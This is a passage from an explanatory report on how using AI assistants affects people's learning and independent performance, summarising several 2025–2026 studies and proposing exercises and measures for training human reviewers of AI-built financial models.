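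Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the test, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Those without it ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

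How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average test score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
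| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the work averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. But they chose this approach themselves and may have been more motivated or more able, and a group of two is very weak evidence. The test came immediately after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

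Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), argued that the study is about learning new things, not programmers in general. That makes it more relevant to a junior analyst, for whom most of the job is new, than to an experienced one.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three larger experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants practised fractions or reading comprehension, and the researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

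| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants who had the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment screened people with a test before anyone had access to AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

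In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. As in the software study, participants chose how to use the assistant.

Participants also earned the same whether or not they solved the problems, so they had little reason to persist, whereas a junior analyst who wants a promotion has more. The practice sessions lasted only minutes, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would grow or fade over years of work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody yet has the data to tell whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale, and that the effect seems to depend on how people and AI divide the thinking.

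A survey of software developers, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), suggests why a firm might not notice a loss of skill. Developers reported that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code less often to find faults, and lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. These are self-reports, but they raise the possibility that people can keep up their output for some time while doing less of the work that builds understanding.

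### AI as a tutor

AI can also teach trainees by producing practice cases, giving immediate feedback and answering questions they would be embarrassed to ask a manager. One junior analyst told Christ and colleagues about using ChatGPT to learn the history of a company that rivals had covered for years.

The evidence for AI tutors is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. CFA Institute's article on entry-level jobs mentions an experiment by the BCG Henderson Institute suggesting that AI-based training can be more engaging than traditional training. However, trainees can find a course engaging without learning much from it.

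An AI tutor for reviewers could ask a trainee to forecast a company's earnings, question the forecast's weakest assumption, and only then reveal its own forecast. The firm should not build the tutor on the same model the trainee will later check. A trainee who learns that model's reasoning may also learn its mistakes, and would then be less likely to catch them.

Trainees also need to do some work without AI. CFA Institute's *AI in Investment Management* (2025), an earlier post with the same main title as the one on scenario analysis, recommends periodic "AI-free" exercises, such as valuing a company by hand. If a financial model takes six hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, building one a month by hand takes each trainee 60 more hours a year. A firm that counts only this year's output will be tempted to skip these exercises, because the benefit comes years later, when the trainee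 has to judge a model built by AI.

### Matching exercises to skills

A firm can test each of a reviewer's skills separately. It should use test cases that weren't in the practice set, so that reviewers can't pass by remembering the answers.

| Skill | Exercise | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Examine backtests, some with planted look-ahead bias or missing trading costs | Share of flaws found, and share of sound backtests wrongly rejected |
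| Market structure | Plan the sale of a large position in a simulated crisis | Gap between the estimated and simulated cost of selling, and time taken to alert the right person |
| Knowledge of firms | Forecast a company's earnings without AI | Size of the errors, and their correlation with the AI's |
| Knowledge of the model | Predict how its recommendation will change when one input changes, then run it | Share of changes predicted correctly |
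| Calibration | Give probabilities for past cases with hidden outcomes, and for new ones | Brier score, and how often events given a 70% chance happen |
| Willingness to dissent | Review recommendations that a senior colleague has endorsed, some with planted errors | Share of errors challenged, and share of sound recommendations challenged |
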